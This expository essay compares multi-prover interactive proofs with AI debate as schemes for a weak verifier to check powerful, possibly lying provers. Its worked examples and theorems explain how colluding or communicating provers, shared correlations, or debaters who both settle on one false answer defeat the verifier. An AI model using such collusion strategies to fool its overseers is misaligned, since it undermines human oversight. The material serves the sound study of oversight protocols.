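# Multi-prover proofs and AI debate: isolation of the provers versus an honest prover

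## What soundness promises and what it assumes

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power decides whether to believe a claim from a far more powerful prover it does not trust. The verifier cannot work out the answer alone and often could not read a full written proof, so it asks randomly chosen questions and accepts or rejects the claim based on the replies. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai did so independently the same year.

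Two later proposals add a second prover. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988), the verifier questions two provers who cannot talk to each other, so it can check one's answers against the other's. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Both schemes have a weak verifier and two strong provers, but they make different assumptions about the provers. The 1988 scheme works even if both provers lie, so long as they are isolated from each other during the questioning. Debate doesn't require isolation, but it does require one of the debaters to be honest. When the AI systems being checked might coordinate, it matters a great deal which of these conditions can be met.

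### One prover and a hidden coin

An interactive proof guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover follows the protocol. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. The soundness error is the highest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false claim accepted.

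*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) introduces the subject to mathematicians with a standard example about two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other. The verifier tosses a coin in private to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and sends the shuffled copy to the prover, asking which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a prover with unlimited computing power can compare the copy with each original and always answer correctly. If it is false, the copy carries no information about the coin, and any prover is right half the time, however clever it is. After twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses, its chance of answering correctly every time is about one in a million.

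The only prover in this example may be lying, and there is no opponent to expose it. The verifier is protected because the prover cannot see the coin. With only one prover, even that secrecy is not necessary. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any claim provable with private coins is also provable with public ones, using two more rounds.

### Where the word "honest" enters

The definition for several provers has the same form. Let L be the set of true claims of some kind, x a particular claim, and P₁, …, Pₖ the provers. With the thresholds that Ben-Or and colleagues used, a multi-prover interactive proof (MIP) for L is a verifier V that meets two conditions.

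Completeness: there exist P₁, …, Pₖ such that, for every x ∈ L, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P₁, …, Pₖ] > 2/3.

Soundness: for every x ∉ L and for all P₁′, …, Pₖ′, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P₁′, …, Pₖ′] < 1/3.

Some team of provers can usually convince the verifier of any true claim, but no team can usually convince it of a false one. The exact probabilities matter little because the verifier can repeat the protocol. If true claims always pass and false ones pass with probability at most c, then running the protocol t times in sequence, with fresh random bits each time, reduces the soundness error to at most cᵗ.

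The soundness condition applies to all teams of provers, including those in which every member lies, so it does not assume an honest prover. Only completeness refers to honest provers, and there the term is little more than a label. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund use "honest provers" for the particular machines P₁, …, Pₖ that completeness requires to exist, and call any other collection dishonest. They add that one may assume the honest provers never try to get a false claim accepted, but that the formal definition does not require this. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, by Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), gives a modern two-prover version with the same division. The verifier accepts when the claim is true and the provers answer correctly, and rejects with high probability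 when the claim is false, whether or not the answers are correct.

The belief that one prover must be honest probably arises when readers see "the honest provers convince the verifier" in the completeness condition and carry the word "honest" over to soundness. Soundness doesn't require any prover to be honest, and completeness generally needs all of them to cooperate, because a single prover who answers wrongly may get a true claim rejected. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the claim is true, whoever the provers are, but rejection shows only that these provers failed to prove it. To establish that the claim is false, the verifier needs a proof of the opposite claim.

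### What isolation rules out

The "for all" in the soundness condition covers every lie the provers could tell, but only if the provers are isolated. Isolation means that each prover's replies may depend on the claim and on its own conversation with the verifier, but not on anything that passed between the verifier and the other prover. Ben-Or and colleagues still let the provers agree on the best joint strategy before the questioning starts and give them a shared supply of random bits. After that, the provers may neither send each other messages nor see each other's exchanges with the verifier.

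A small example shows how much the restriction matters. Take the false claim that each corner of a triangle can be coloured red or blue so that every side joins two different colours. The verifier picks a side at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks the second prover for the colour of that corner alone. It accepts if the first prover named two different colours and the second prover gave the same colour as the first for the shared corner.

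If the provers are isolated, the second prover sees only the name of a corner, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the triangle, perhaps one the provers drew at random beforehand. Any such colouring gives the same colour to both ends of at least one side. The verifier picks such a side with probability at least 1/3. The first prover has to name two different colours, so it must then contradict the second prover at one end, and half the time that is the end the verifier has asked the second prover about. Isolated provers therefore pass a run with probability at most 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, however well they prepare, and pass 26 runs with probability below 1/100. If the first prover can tell the second which side it was asked about and what it replied, the second can repeat the right colour, and the pair passes every time.

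*Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) gives the general form of this check and warns that it relies heavily on the provers not communicating. The second question is meant to ensure that both provers answer from one fixed assignment, but a prover who knows both questions can pass the check without one.

Babai and colleagues point out that when a two-prover protocol of this kind is repeated many times, the error bound holds even if the provers talk between repetitions. Talking then only helps them prepare for the next run, whose random questions they have not yet seen. Within a run, however, isolation has to be thorough, because a prover might learn something even from when a question arrives. Babai and colleagues exclude such signals by definition, and note that the verifier can remove them in practice by fixing the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance.

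The verifier cannot establish by questioning the provers that they are isolated. Ben-Or and colleagues leave the verifier to ensure isolation, and describe their scheme as replacing an assumption about hard computational problems with physical separation. Czerner and colleagues, whose provers are programs that help to check the output of a logic solver, say outright that the verifier cannot check that two provers are independent, so any practical use involves some trust. They conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide safety but do not suit settings that need security. That seems right where the provers share a machine controlled by a determined adversary, but less obviously so where the verifier controls the rooms, wires or computers that keep the provers apart.

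### The condition for debate

In August 2019, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, compared the two conditions in a comment about using debate to protect a person from manipulative advice by an AI. Kosoy wrote that in the classical theory, no prover can convince the verifier of a false proposition. In a debate proof system, the verifier reaches the correct conclusion if at least one prover is honest, but "we don't guarantee anything when both provers are dishonest".

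In Kosoy's example, two provers each say which side of a two-sided game has a winning strategy. If they disagree, each plays for the side it named, and the verifier accepts the winner's answer. An honest prover names the side that can force a win and plays it well, so it beats any opponent. But if both provers name the wrong side, they have no disagreement to play out, and the verifier is left with a false answer that neither has challenged.

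*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a formal version, in which P₁ argues for the claim and P₂ against it. In the conditions below, primes again mark provers who may do anything, and "high" and "low" stand for suitable thresholds.

Completeness of debate: for every x ∈ L and for all P₂′, Pr[V accepts x after hearing P₁ and P₂′] is high.

Soundness of debate: for every x ∉ L and for all P₁′, Pr[V accepts x after hearing P₁′ and P₂] is low.

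Each condition leaves one debater without a prime, and neither covers the case in which both have one. Chiesa and colleagues call the reliance on an honest prover a strong assumption. In their argument, they treat the opponent P₂ and the verifier as a single machine that questions P₁, so the soundness of the debate is the ordinary single-prover soundness of that machine. When the claim is false, the honest debater is therefore a trusted, powerful assistant to the verifier, though the verifier does not know in advance which debater that is. A multi-prover proof has no trusted prover when the claim is false.

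Debate assumes that one debater is honest. If that holds, the verifier can believe a rejection as well as an acceptance, because the honest debater defends a true claim against sabotage.

### How far each kind of proof reaches

The assumptions also determine which claims a verifier can check. Complexity theorists describe this range using classes of problems, and they measure time and memory as functions of n, the length of the problem's description. Time or memory grows polynomially if it grows like n² or n³, and exponentially if it grows like 2ⁿ.

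NP is the class of problems whose solutions are short and can be checked in polynomial time, even where finding them seems hard. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a board game that lasts a polynomial number of moves. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, as with colouring a map so large that one can describe it only by a short program that generates it. NP lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than NP, and most researchers believe it is also larger than PSPACE.

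IP, the class of claims that have a single-prover interactive proof, equals PSPACE. Adi Shamir completed the proof in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The verifier can therefore check any claim in PSPACE with a single prover that may lie, so soundness does not in itself depend on isolation or honesty. Babai and colleagues proved that MIP = NEXP, so using two isolated provers extends the range of claims the verifier can check from PSPACE to NEXP.

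Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, model AI oversight with a single prover because they doubt that one can rely on two AI models being equally capable and one of them being truthful. They also explain that the classical theorem does not settle the matter, because it concerns computations that the verifier can write down in full. The correctness of an AI's output may depend on an oracle, a source of answers such as human judgement that one can query but not inspect.

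With an ordinary, non-quantum verifier, a multi-prover proof loses its extra range if the provers can talk freely, because one machine could then play all the parts. Ben Or, Hassidim and Pilpel (2008) note in *Quantum Multi Prover Interactive Proofs with Communicating Provers* that such provers are equivalent to a single prover, which limits the verifier to PSPACE. Their main result is a sound protocol for all of NEXP in which the verifier can send quantum messages and the two provers can talk freely over classical channels but share no quantum entanglement. Some two-prover protocols stay sound even when the provers talk. For example, a verifier could run a single-prover proof with the first and ignore the second. The protocols that fail are those whose soundness comes from checking the provers against each other, as with the triangle.

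### Lying and talking

We can distinguish these assumptions in any protocol by asking who must be honest, who must be isolated, what happens if all the provers lie, and what happens if they communicate with each other.

The last two are easy to confuse because "collusion" can mean either agreeing on a lie or passing signals while telling it, but the protocols treat these very differently. A multi-prover proof can handle provers who have rehearsed a false story together, but even a brief message between them during the questioning can ruin it. In a debate, private messages do no harm as long as one debater sticks to the honest strategy, because that strategy has to win against every opponent, including one who sends it messages. A debate is ruined if both debaters have settled on the same false answer beforehand, even if they never communicate again.

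## The two-prover model of 1988, with a worked example

Ben-Or and colleagues were working on cryptography when they added a second prover in 1988. Their main aim was to remove an unproven assumption, not to check harder claims.

The assumption concerned zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A customer could use one to show a cash machine that she knows a secret without giving it away. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson had shown that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody had proved that any exist, and almost all of the few candidates came from number theory. One candidate was multiplying two large primes, and a fast method of factoring would have made proofs built on it insecure.

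With a single prover, this seemed unavoidable. Earlier results implied that if all of NP had perfect zero-knowledge proofs, which give nothing away even to a verifier with unlimited computing power, then a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse to its second level, which most researchers think is very unlikely. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that with two provers, every claim in NP has a perfect zero-knowledge proof. Their result needs no unproven assumption about computation, but it does require keeping the provers apart.

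The 1988 paper that introduced the model compares the verifier to an interrogator and the provers to two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi. The suspects are questioned in separate rooms, where they can't predict the interrogator's random questions or consult each other about the answers. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, use a similar example of two people suspected of robbing a bank. They point out that separate rooms help the suspects if they are innocent, because the police have more reason to believe matching accounts from people who could not confer.

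Ben-Or and colleagues had a practical use in mind, in which a bank customer inserts two cards into a machine that then keeps the cards from communicating. The four also applied for a patent, *Multiprover interactive verification system*, in which they suggest keeping the two units apart by physical distance and by jamming any channel between them.

### One prover commits, the other reveals

The second prover replaces one-way functions in a step called commitment, in which the sender fixes a bit (a 0 or a 1) and reveals it later. Until then, the receiver can't read the bit and the sender can't change it.

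A single prover could hide the bit by adding a random number that only it knows. But Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it could lie about the number when opening the envelope, and so produce whichever bit it wanted. In the two-prover scheme, a different prover opens the envelope, and that prover doesn't know enough to lie without risking being caught.

Before the questioning, the provers agree on a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a bit m, they and the verifier do the following:

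1. The verifier tosses a coin and tells only the first prover the result.
2. On heads, the first prover keeps r as it is. On tails, it swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 0 alone.
3. The first prover adds m to this number and sends the verifier the remainder after division by 3.

To open the commitment, the second prover sends r, and the verifier, who knows the coin, works out m.

The message hides the bit because r is random, so the remainder is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever m is and however the coin fell. The provers also can't easily change the bit. Suppose that r = 1 and m = 1. The first prover sends 2 on heads and 0 on tails. To make the verifier read the bit as 0, the second prover has to claim that r was 2 if the coin fell heads, or 0 if it fell tails. It doesn't know how the coin fell, so it guesses wrong half the time. With n separate commitments to the same bit, the chance of changing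 all of them without detection falls to 1/2ⁿ.

Ben-Or and colleagues build a full proof on this. The provers claim that a graph has a round trip along its lines that visits every point exactly once. The first prover shuffles the names of the points, then commits to the shuffle and to a table showing which points are joined by lines in the shuffled graph. The verifier tosses another coin. On one result, the second prover opens all the commitments, and the verifier checks that the table describes the original graph under the new names. On the other, the second prover opens only the table entries along the round trip.

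If the graph has no round trip, no table can pass both checks, so the provers fail about half the time unless they change a commitment. If it has one, the verifier sees either a random shuffle, which it could have produced alone, or a round trip through points whose names it can't match to the original ones. The second prover only reads out pieces of the random string it shares with the first. The provers are kept apart only to convince the verifier. If they talk to each other, the customer's secret is as safe as before, but the verifier no longer has a reason to believe the proof.

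### When a ban on messages is not enough

Fehr and Fillinger (2015), in *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks*, describe a neater commitment that Claude Crépeau and three co-authors devised. The provers share a random string r, and the verifier sends the first prover a random string a of n bits. To commit to 0, the first prover replies with r. To commit to 1, it replies with r ⊕ a, which is r with each bit flipped wherever a has a 1. The second prover opens the commitment by sending r. To be able to open it either way, the second prover would need to know two strings that differ exactly by a, and so would have to know a, which the verifier sent only to the first prover.

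Crépeau, Salvail and colleagues showed in *Two Provers in Isolation* (2011) that this argument doesn't prove a ban on messages is enough. A cheating prover needs only the string for the bit it decides to reveal, not both strings. They imagine a box with a slot in each prover's room. Each prover puts in a bit and gets back a bit that looks random, but the two outputs differ exactly when both inputs were 1. Neither prover learns anything about the other's input, so the box carries no messages. But the provers can still use it to cheat. The first prover feeds in the bits of a and sends the outputs as its commitment. The second can then choose which bit to reveal, feed that bit in once for each position, and read off a string that opens the commitment to it.

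Provers who share only random bits can correctly imitate one use of this box at most 75% of the time. Provers who share entangled quantum particles can reach about 85%, which is enough to break a version of the commitment that tolerates a few errors. So isolation must exclude such correlations as well as messages, or the verifier needs a protocol that withstands them.

The verifier can also break the isolation by accident. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2019) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd protocol. The verifier sends a secret random string to the first prover, passes the first prover's reply to the second, and accepts if the second can name the secret. The provers can't communicate directly, but they succeed if the first replies with the secret, because the verifier then passes it to the second.

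The same mistake can be hard to spot in real protocols when a later question depends on an earlier answer. Crépeau and Yang argue that existing zero-knowledge proofs in which the verifier carries messages between provers may well be sound, but that nobody has written a full proof of this. A verifier can avoid the problem by choosing all the questions before hearing any answers.

### Four points and three colours

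The following game meets that condition and is small enough to work out completely. It uses four points, with a line between every two of them. The provers claim that one can colour the points red, blue and green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is false, because with only three colours, two of the four points must share one, and a line joins them.

In each round the verifier privately tosses a coin. On heads, it picks one of the four points at random, asks both provers for its colour, and requires the same answer. On tails, it picks two different points at random, asks each prover about one of them, and requires different answers. Each prover sees the name of only one point, and all four names are equally likely under either test, so a prover can't tell which test the verifier is running. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues,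 2010) describes the same kind of proof for any graph and any number of colours.

Suppose first that the provers settle every answer in advance. Then the first prover's strategy is a list f that gives a colour f(v) for each point v, and the second prover has a list g of its own. Let k be the number of points on which the lists disagree. Let m be the number of ways to send the provers two different points and get the same colour from both. The verifier asks about any given single point with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. There are twelve ways to send two different points to the two provers, so each comes up with probability 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/24. This gives

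Pr[the provers pass a round] = 1 − k/8 − m/24.

If the lists are identical, then k = 0 and two of the four points, say u and v, must have the same colour. The provers fail if one gets u and the other gets v, in either order, so m is at least 2 and they pass with probability at most 1 − 2/24 = 11/12. A shared list with just one repeated colour, such as red, blue, green, red, reaches this bound. If the lists disagree anywhere, k is at least 1 and the provers pass with probability at most 7/8, which is lower.

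Random choices don't improve the provers' best chance of passing. Provers who share random bits or toss their own coins are in effect drawing a pair of lists at random, so their chance of passing is an average over those pairs, which can't exceed the chance for the best pair. The value of the game for isolated provers who are both lying is therefore 11/12, even with unlimited time to prepare.

One round is weak evidence, since lying provers usually pass it. But if the verifier plays 53 rounds, one after another with fresh random choices, and accepts only if the provers pass them all, lying provers succeed with probability at most (11/12)⁵³, or about 0.99%. After 52 rounds the bound is still 1.08%. As with the triangle, talking between rounds doesn't help the provers.

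This calculation holds only if the rounds are played one after another. Fortnow and colleagues had earlier assumed that a verifier could send the questions for many rounds at once and still multiply the probabilities, and they later withdrew two results that relied on this. Their counterexample is a game that isolated provers win half the time. When the verifier plays two copies at once, the provers can win both with probability 3/8, rather than the 1/4 that multiplying would give. Each prover sees both its questions before answering either, so the pair can arrange to lose both copies together more often, and therefore also to win both together more often. Ran Raz later proved that in two-prover games which isolated provers can't always win, their chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially with the number of copies played at once, though it may fall more slowly than when the copies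 are played in sequence.

The number of rounds also grows with the graph. Cleve and colleagues let the verifier choose evenly among the points and lines, and show that liars then pass a round with probability at most 1 − 1/(number of points + number of lines). On the four-point graph this gives 9/10, slightly better for the verifier than the coin toss above, and 44 rounds are enough to get below 1%. For a graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 lines, liars are guaranteed to fail only one round in 6,000 on average, so the verifier needs about 27,600 rounds, though each answer is still a single colour.

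The 11/12 figure applies to provers who share only plans and random bits. On some graphs, provers who share entanglement can pass every colouring test without communicating, even with fewer colours than the graph needs. The first example small enough to write down had 32,768 points. *On the quantum chromatic gap* (Ciardo, 2025) reports that later work has reduced the smallest explicit example to 14 points.

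### Why matching answers prove nothing

In the four-point game, the verifier cannot catch the best liars by checking whether their answers match. They agree on a list of answers and both stick to it, so they never fail the test that asks them about the same point. If the verifier ran only that test, the provers could call every point red and pass every time.

The other test is just as useless on its own, because the first prover could always answer red and the second always blue. Their answers would differ every time, even though no single colouring would produce them. The table shows how some strategies do on each test.

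| Strategy | Passes when the point is the same | Passes when the points differ | Passes a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list: red, blue, green, red | always | 5/6 | 11/12 |
| Both always answer red | always | never | 1/2 |
| First always red, second always blue | never | always | 1/2 |
| Each picks a colour at random, alone | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Second prover also sees the first's question | always | always | 1 |

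The tests work because the verifier mixes them and the provers can't tell them apart. Equality tests, which ask both provers about the same point, force them to answer from one list, so the verifier can check that list against the claim by asking about different points. Provers who share a list that doesn't satisfy the claim pass every equality test and fail only when asked about points where the list breaks the claimed rule.

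The alibi comparison is slightly misleading. Real suspects trip up because they can't rehearse every detail, and an interrogator might find a question they forgot to discuss. The provers in the model have unlimited computing power and can prepare an answer to every possible question, of which the four-point game has only four. They can still be caught because no complete set of answers fits the claim, so preparation can reduce the number of bad spots but can't remove them all. If some false claim did have a consistent set of answers that passed every check the verifier makes, isolating the provers would not protect against it.

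### Provers who can talk

The strategy in the last row of the table is simple. The first prover always answers red. The second sees both questions and answers red if the points are the same and blue if they differ. The pair passes every round, so the value of the game rises from 11/12 to 1 and more rounds don't help the verifier. With a slightly different strategy, the provers can still pass every round if the second prover knows only which half of the four points contains the first prover's point, which is one bit of information.

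Provers who can talk freely count as one prover, since each can forward everything it hears. In lecture notes, Harsha (2021) states the converse, that one prover can simulate several only if they all know each other's questions or answers.

Asking one prover two questions in turn doesn't recreate the game either, because the prover remembers the first point when it hears the second and can adjust its answer. The verifier needs a prover that must answer about the second point without knowing the first.

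Ben-Or and colleagues use this difference to show that two provers can prove anything that a larger number k can. The verifier sends all its coin tosses to the first prover, who writes out the conversations that all k provers would have had. Since this prover knows every question, it could invent conversations that fit together. The verifier therefore picks one of the k roles at random and has the second prover play it, sending the questions one at a time. If the answers don't match what the first prover wrote, the verifier rejects.

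To get a false claim accepted, the first prover must usually write at least one conversation that differs from what the second prover would say in that role, and the verifier replays that conversation with probability at least 1/k. The verifier repeats the procedure to make the remaining error small. The check works even though the first prover knows everything and the second knows almost nothing, because the second can't find out what the first has written.

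### One liar can sink a true claim

The provers' claim has been false so far. It becomes true if we remove the line between two of the four points, because those two can then both be red and the others blue and green, so three colours are enough. The verifier plays as before, except that when it asks about two different points, it picks only points joined by a line. If both provers answer from this colouring, they pass every round.

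Now suppose that the first prover does this, but the second wants the verifier to reject. For every point, the second prover names a colour other than the agreed one. It then fails every equality test, so the pair fails each round with probability at least 1/2. The chance that they survive 53 rounds is at most 1/2⁵³, or about one in nine quadrillion. The second prover could also refuse to answer, and the verifier would reject in the first round. The first prover can't prevent this, because it is isolated too and doesn't hear what the other says.

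The verifier can't get the true claim accepted by tolerating a few failures. Two skilful liars defending the false claim about the original graph fail only about one round in twelve, whereas one saboteur can make a true claim fail at least half the rounds. Any tolerance high enough to accept the true claim would also accept the false one. The verifier also can't tell which prover to blame. If one calls a point red and the other calls it blue, the verifier knows only that they aren't answering from the same list.

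Ben-Or and colleagues proved that any two-prover proof can be converted into one where the verifier never rejects a true claim if both provers follow the protocol. Bad luck therefore can't cause such provers to fail, but a prover could still sabotage a true claim by breaking the protocol.

Isolating the provers makes the verifier's acceptances reliable but not its rejections, so whether isolation is enough depends on which error is worse. It suits the bank, because one faulty card can lock a customer out of her own account, which is annoying, but two forged cards that lack her secret will almost certainly be rejected.

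## Checking an exponentially long proof with two provers

The colouring test from the four-point game needs more rounds as the graph grows, and on an exponentially large graph it would need exponentially many. In 1990 Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a correct solution of exponential length exists. Isolation forces the provers to answer as if they were reading from a document they can no longer change. An algebraic encoding makes any mistake in that document show up almost everywhere, so the verifier can find it with a few random questions.

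### Isolated provers and a fixed table

The idea of the document comes from Fortnow and colleagues, who compared isolated provers with one kind of oracle, a fixed table that holds an answer to every question the verifier could ask. The table is far too long to read, and its answers may be false. But it was completed before the questioning started, so the answer to one question can't depend on which other questions the verifier asks. A single live prover has more freedom because it remembers the earlier questions and can adapt each answer to them.

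Fortnow and colleagues proved that fixed tables and isolated provers can establish exactly the same claims. Replacing provers with a table is mostly routine. The table lists the reply each prover would give to every series of messages it might receive, and the verifier looks up replies instead of asking for them. A false table can't fool the verifier more often than lying provers could, since the provers could answer from the same table.

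Going from a table to provers is harder, because a prover who hears several questions can adapt its answers. Fortnow and colleagues solved this by using enough provers that each answers at most one question. For each lookup, the verifier picks n new provers at random and rejects unless they all agree. The verifier accepts an answer that most of the provers would not give only if all n chosen provers give it, which happens with probability at most (2/3)ⁿ.

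### Two provers in place of the table

Babai and colleagues describe a version that needs only two provers. Suppose the verifier wants to look up q entries in the table. A run then goes as follows:

1. The verifier puts all q questions to prover 1, one after another.
2. It treats the answers as if they came from the table, and rejects if they fail whatever check it was making.
3. It picks one of the q questions at random and puts it to prover 2.
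4. It rejects if the two answers to that question differ.

Prover 1 can adapt its lies during a run, but prover 2 receives only one question per run, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If prover 1 always agrees with that table, the verifier is in effect checking a fixed table, and when the claim is false, no table passes the check except with a tiny probability. To pass more often, prover 1 must give at least one answer that differs from the table. The verifier asks prover 2 that same question with probability at least 1/q, so the provers get a false claim accepted in a run with probability at most about 1 − 1/q.

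With 100 questions, that is a 99% chance of escape per run. Doing 459 runs brings the chance below 1% and takes about 46,000 questions in all. In general, q × n runs bring it below e⁻ⁿ, and q and n are both polynomial.

Babai and colleagues note that the provers may talk between runs and even write a new table for the next one. Within a run, prover 2 must not learn anything about prover 1's questions before answering. Messages from prover 2 to prover 1 are harmless, because prover 1 has finished before prover 2 hears anything.

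### The upper limit

The table also limits what isolated provers can prove. The verifier's questions have polynomial length, so there are at most exponentially many of them, and its coin tosses have at most exponentially many outcomes. Given a table, a computer with exponential time can run the verifier on every outcome and count how often it accepts. Some table passes on nearly all the outcomes if the claim is true, and every table fails on nearly all of them if it is false. A good table is therefore an exponentially long solution that a computer can check in exponential time, which is why Fortnow and colleagues concluded that every claim with a multi-prover proof is in NEXP.

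The limit is lower for a single prover, PSPACE, because a computer can save memory when it searches for the best strategy. It can work out the best reply to each message separately, since that reply affects only the rest of one conversation. This doesn't work for a table, because each entry is used in many conversations that an isolated prover can't tell apart, and a change that helps the liars in one of them may hurt them in another.

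### Making a small mistake large

Babai and colleagues proved that isolated provers can reach this limit, so MIP = NEXP. They start from a problem in NEXP to which every other problem in NEXP reduces. A solution is a table A with a 0 or 1 for each of the 2ˢ strings of s bits. The table must satisfy exponentially many rules, each of which restricts three entries, and a short program can compute any rule on request. The provers claim that a solution exists.

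A false table might break only one rule, so checking a few rules at random isn't enough. Babai and colleagues therefore turn each rule into a penalty, an arithmetic expression that equals 0 when the three entries satisfy the rule and is positive when they don't. They add a further penalty for entries other than 0 and 1. Since no penalty is negative, the penalties can't cancel out, and a table satisfies every rule exactly when they add up to 0. The verifier now has a single equation to check, but the sum in it has exponentially many terms.

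The provers also have to extend the table. The original entries belong to points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The extended table has an entry for every point whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, and it must be multilinear, which means that it changes at a constant rate whenever only one coordinate varies. There is exactly one way to do this. With two coordinates, it is

A(x, y) = A(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + A(0,1)(1 − x)y + A(1,0)x(1 − y) + A(1,1)xy.

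The extension works like an error-correcting code. Changing one entry in a table of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, alters only about a millionth of the original table. But if the coordinates run from 0 to 1,999, the same change alters the extended table at about 99% of its points. This is because the altered entry contributes a product of 20 factors, and each factor is zero for only one of the 2,000 possible values of its coordinate.

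Dishonest provers may use a table that isn't multilinear, so the verifier tests for this first. It picks random lines along which only one coordinate varies, looks up several points on each, and checks that the values fit a straight-line graph. Most of the difficulty in the paper lies in showing that this is enough. Call a line wrong if no straight-line graph fits all but a share δ of its points. If less than a share ε of the lines in each direction are wrong, then the table agrees with some multilinear function except on a share of at most

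3s²(ε + δ + 1/N)

of its points, provided that ε and δ are small enough and N is large enough. Some altered entries may survive the test, but the verifier's later lookups are at random points and will probably miss them.

### The sum-check protocol

The verifier still has to check a sum with exponentially many terms. It uses a method from Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, now known as the sum-check protocol. Let h be a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each. A prover claims that the values of h add up to a when x₁, …, xₘ run through all 2ᵐ combinations of 0 and 1. The protocol removes one variable in each round:

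1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in x₁ alone, which should be the sum of h over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = a. It then picks a random number r₁ and computes g₁(r₁), which becomes the claimed value of the smaller sum in which x₁ = r₁.
3. The two treat x₂ in the same way, and so on, until every variable has a random value. The verifier then evaluates h(r₁, …, rₘ) and compares it with the last claimed value.

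For example, let h(x, y) = x + y + xy. Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5, but the prover claims 6. The correct polynomial for the first round is 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover has to send a different polynomial whose values add up to 6, say 4x + 1. The verifier picks r₁ = 7 at random from 0 to 99, so the claimed value is 29 and the true one is 22. The prover must therefore lie again, and sends 15y + 7 where the correct polynomial is 8y + 7. If r₂ = 12, the last claimed value is 187. The verifier works out that h(7, 12) = 103 and rejects.

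The liar escapes only if the verifier picks a random number at which the false polynomial and the correct one agree. In the example, they agree only at 0 in each round, so the chance of escape is below 2%. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier draws its random numbers from a set of size K, the liar escapes over all m rounds with probability at most dm/K. The verifier thus checks a sum of 2ᵐ terms in m rounds.

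The protocol grew out of work on proofs with several provers, but it needs only one. Babai recounts in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that Noam Nisan announced on 27 November 1989 that several provers could establish the value of a permanent, a number that is easy to define for any square grid of numbers but very hard to compute. Two weeks later, Nisan and three colleagues found a way to do it with a single prover. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE followed on 26 December, and the manuscript showing that MIP = NEXP came on 17 January 1990.

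### Where the proof uses isolation

With a single prover, the sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating h from a formula. In the proof for NEXP, the verifier can't do this alone, because h depends on the exponentially long table A, and the verifier needs A's entries at three random points. If the prover could choose those entries after seeing the random numbers, a lying prover would choose values that made the last comparison come out right, such as an entry that made h(7, 12) equal 187 in the example above.

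The multilinearity test would fail in the same way. A prover who knew which line the verifier was testing could make up values that were linear along it, then make up different values for the next line, without having any consistent table.

Isolation prevents both tricks. The verifier carries out the whole protocol with prover 1, including the lookups, and then repeats one randomly chosen lookup with prover 2. Prover 2 hears only the coordinates of one point. It doesn't know what prover 1 said in the sum-check or which other points the verifier looked up, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. As before, prover 1 has to follow prover 2's table or risk a mismatch.

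Honest provers benefit as much as dishonest ones from preparing together, because a problem may have many correct solutions. If each prover answered from a different solution, their answers would conflict and the verifier would reject a true claim. They must agree on one solution beforehand or use a common rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order.

The result surprised complexity theorists, partly because Fortnow and colleagues had shown that the corresponding statement fails when everyone has access to a suitably chosen oracle. It was also the first proof that a verifier can efficiently check some claims that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, since NEXP provably contains such problems. The verifier must toss coins to do this, because provers who could predict every question could prove only claims in NP, however many provers there were.

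### From the theorem to working systems

Babai and Fortnow, with Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy, soon adapted the method to proofs and computations of ordinary size. They showed how to rewrite a mathematical proof so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few randomly chosen places. In 1991 the four wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers have unreliable software and untested hardware (quoted in Walfish and Blumberg, 2015, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*).

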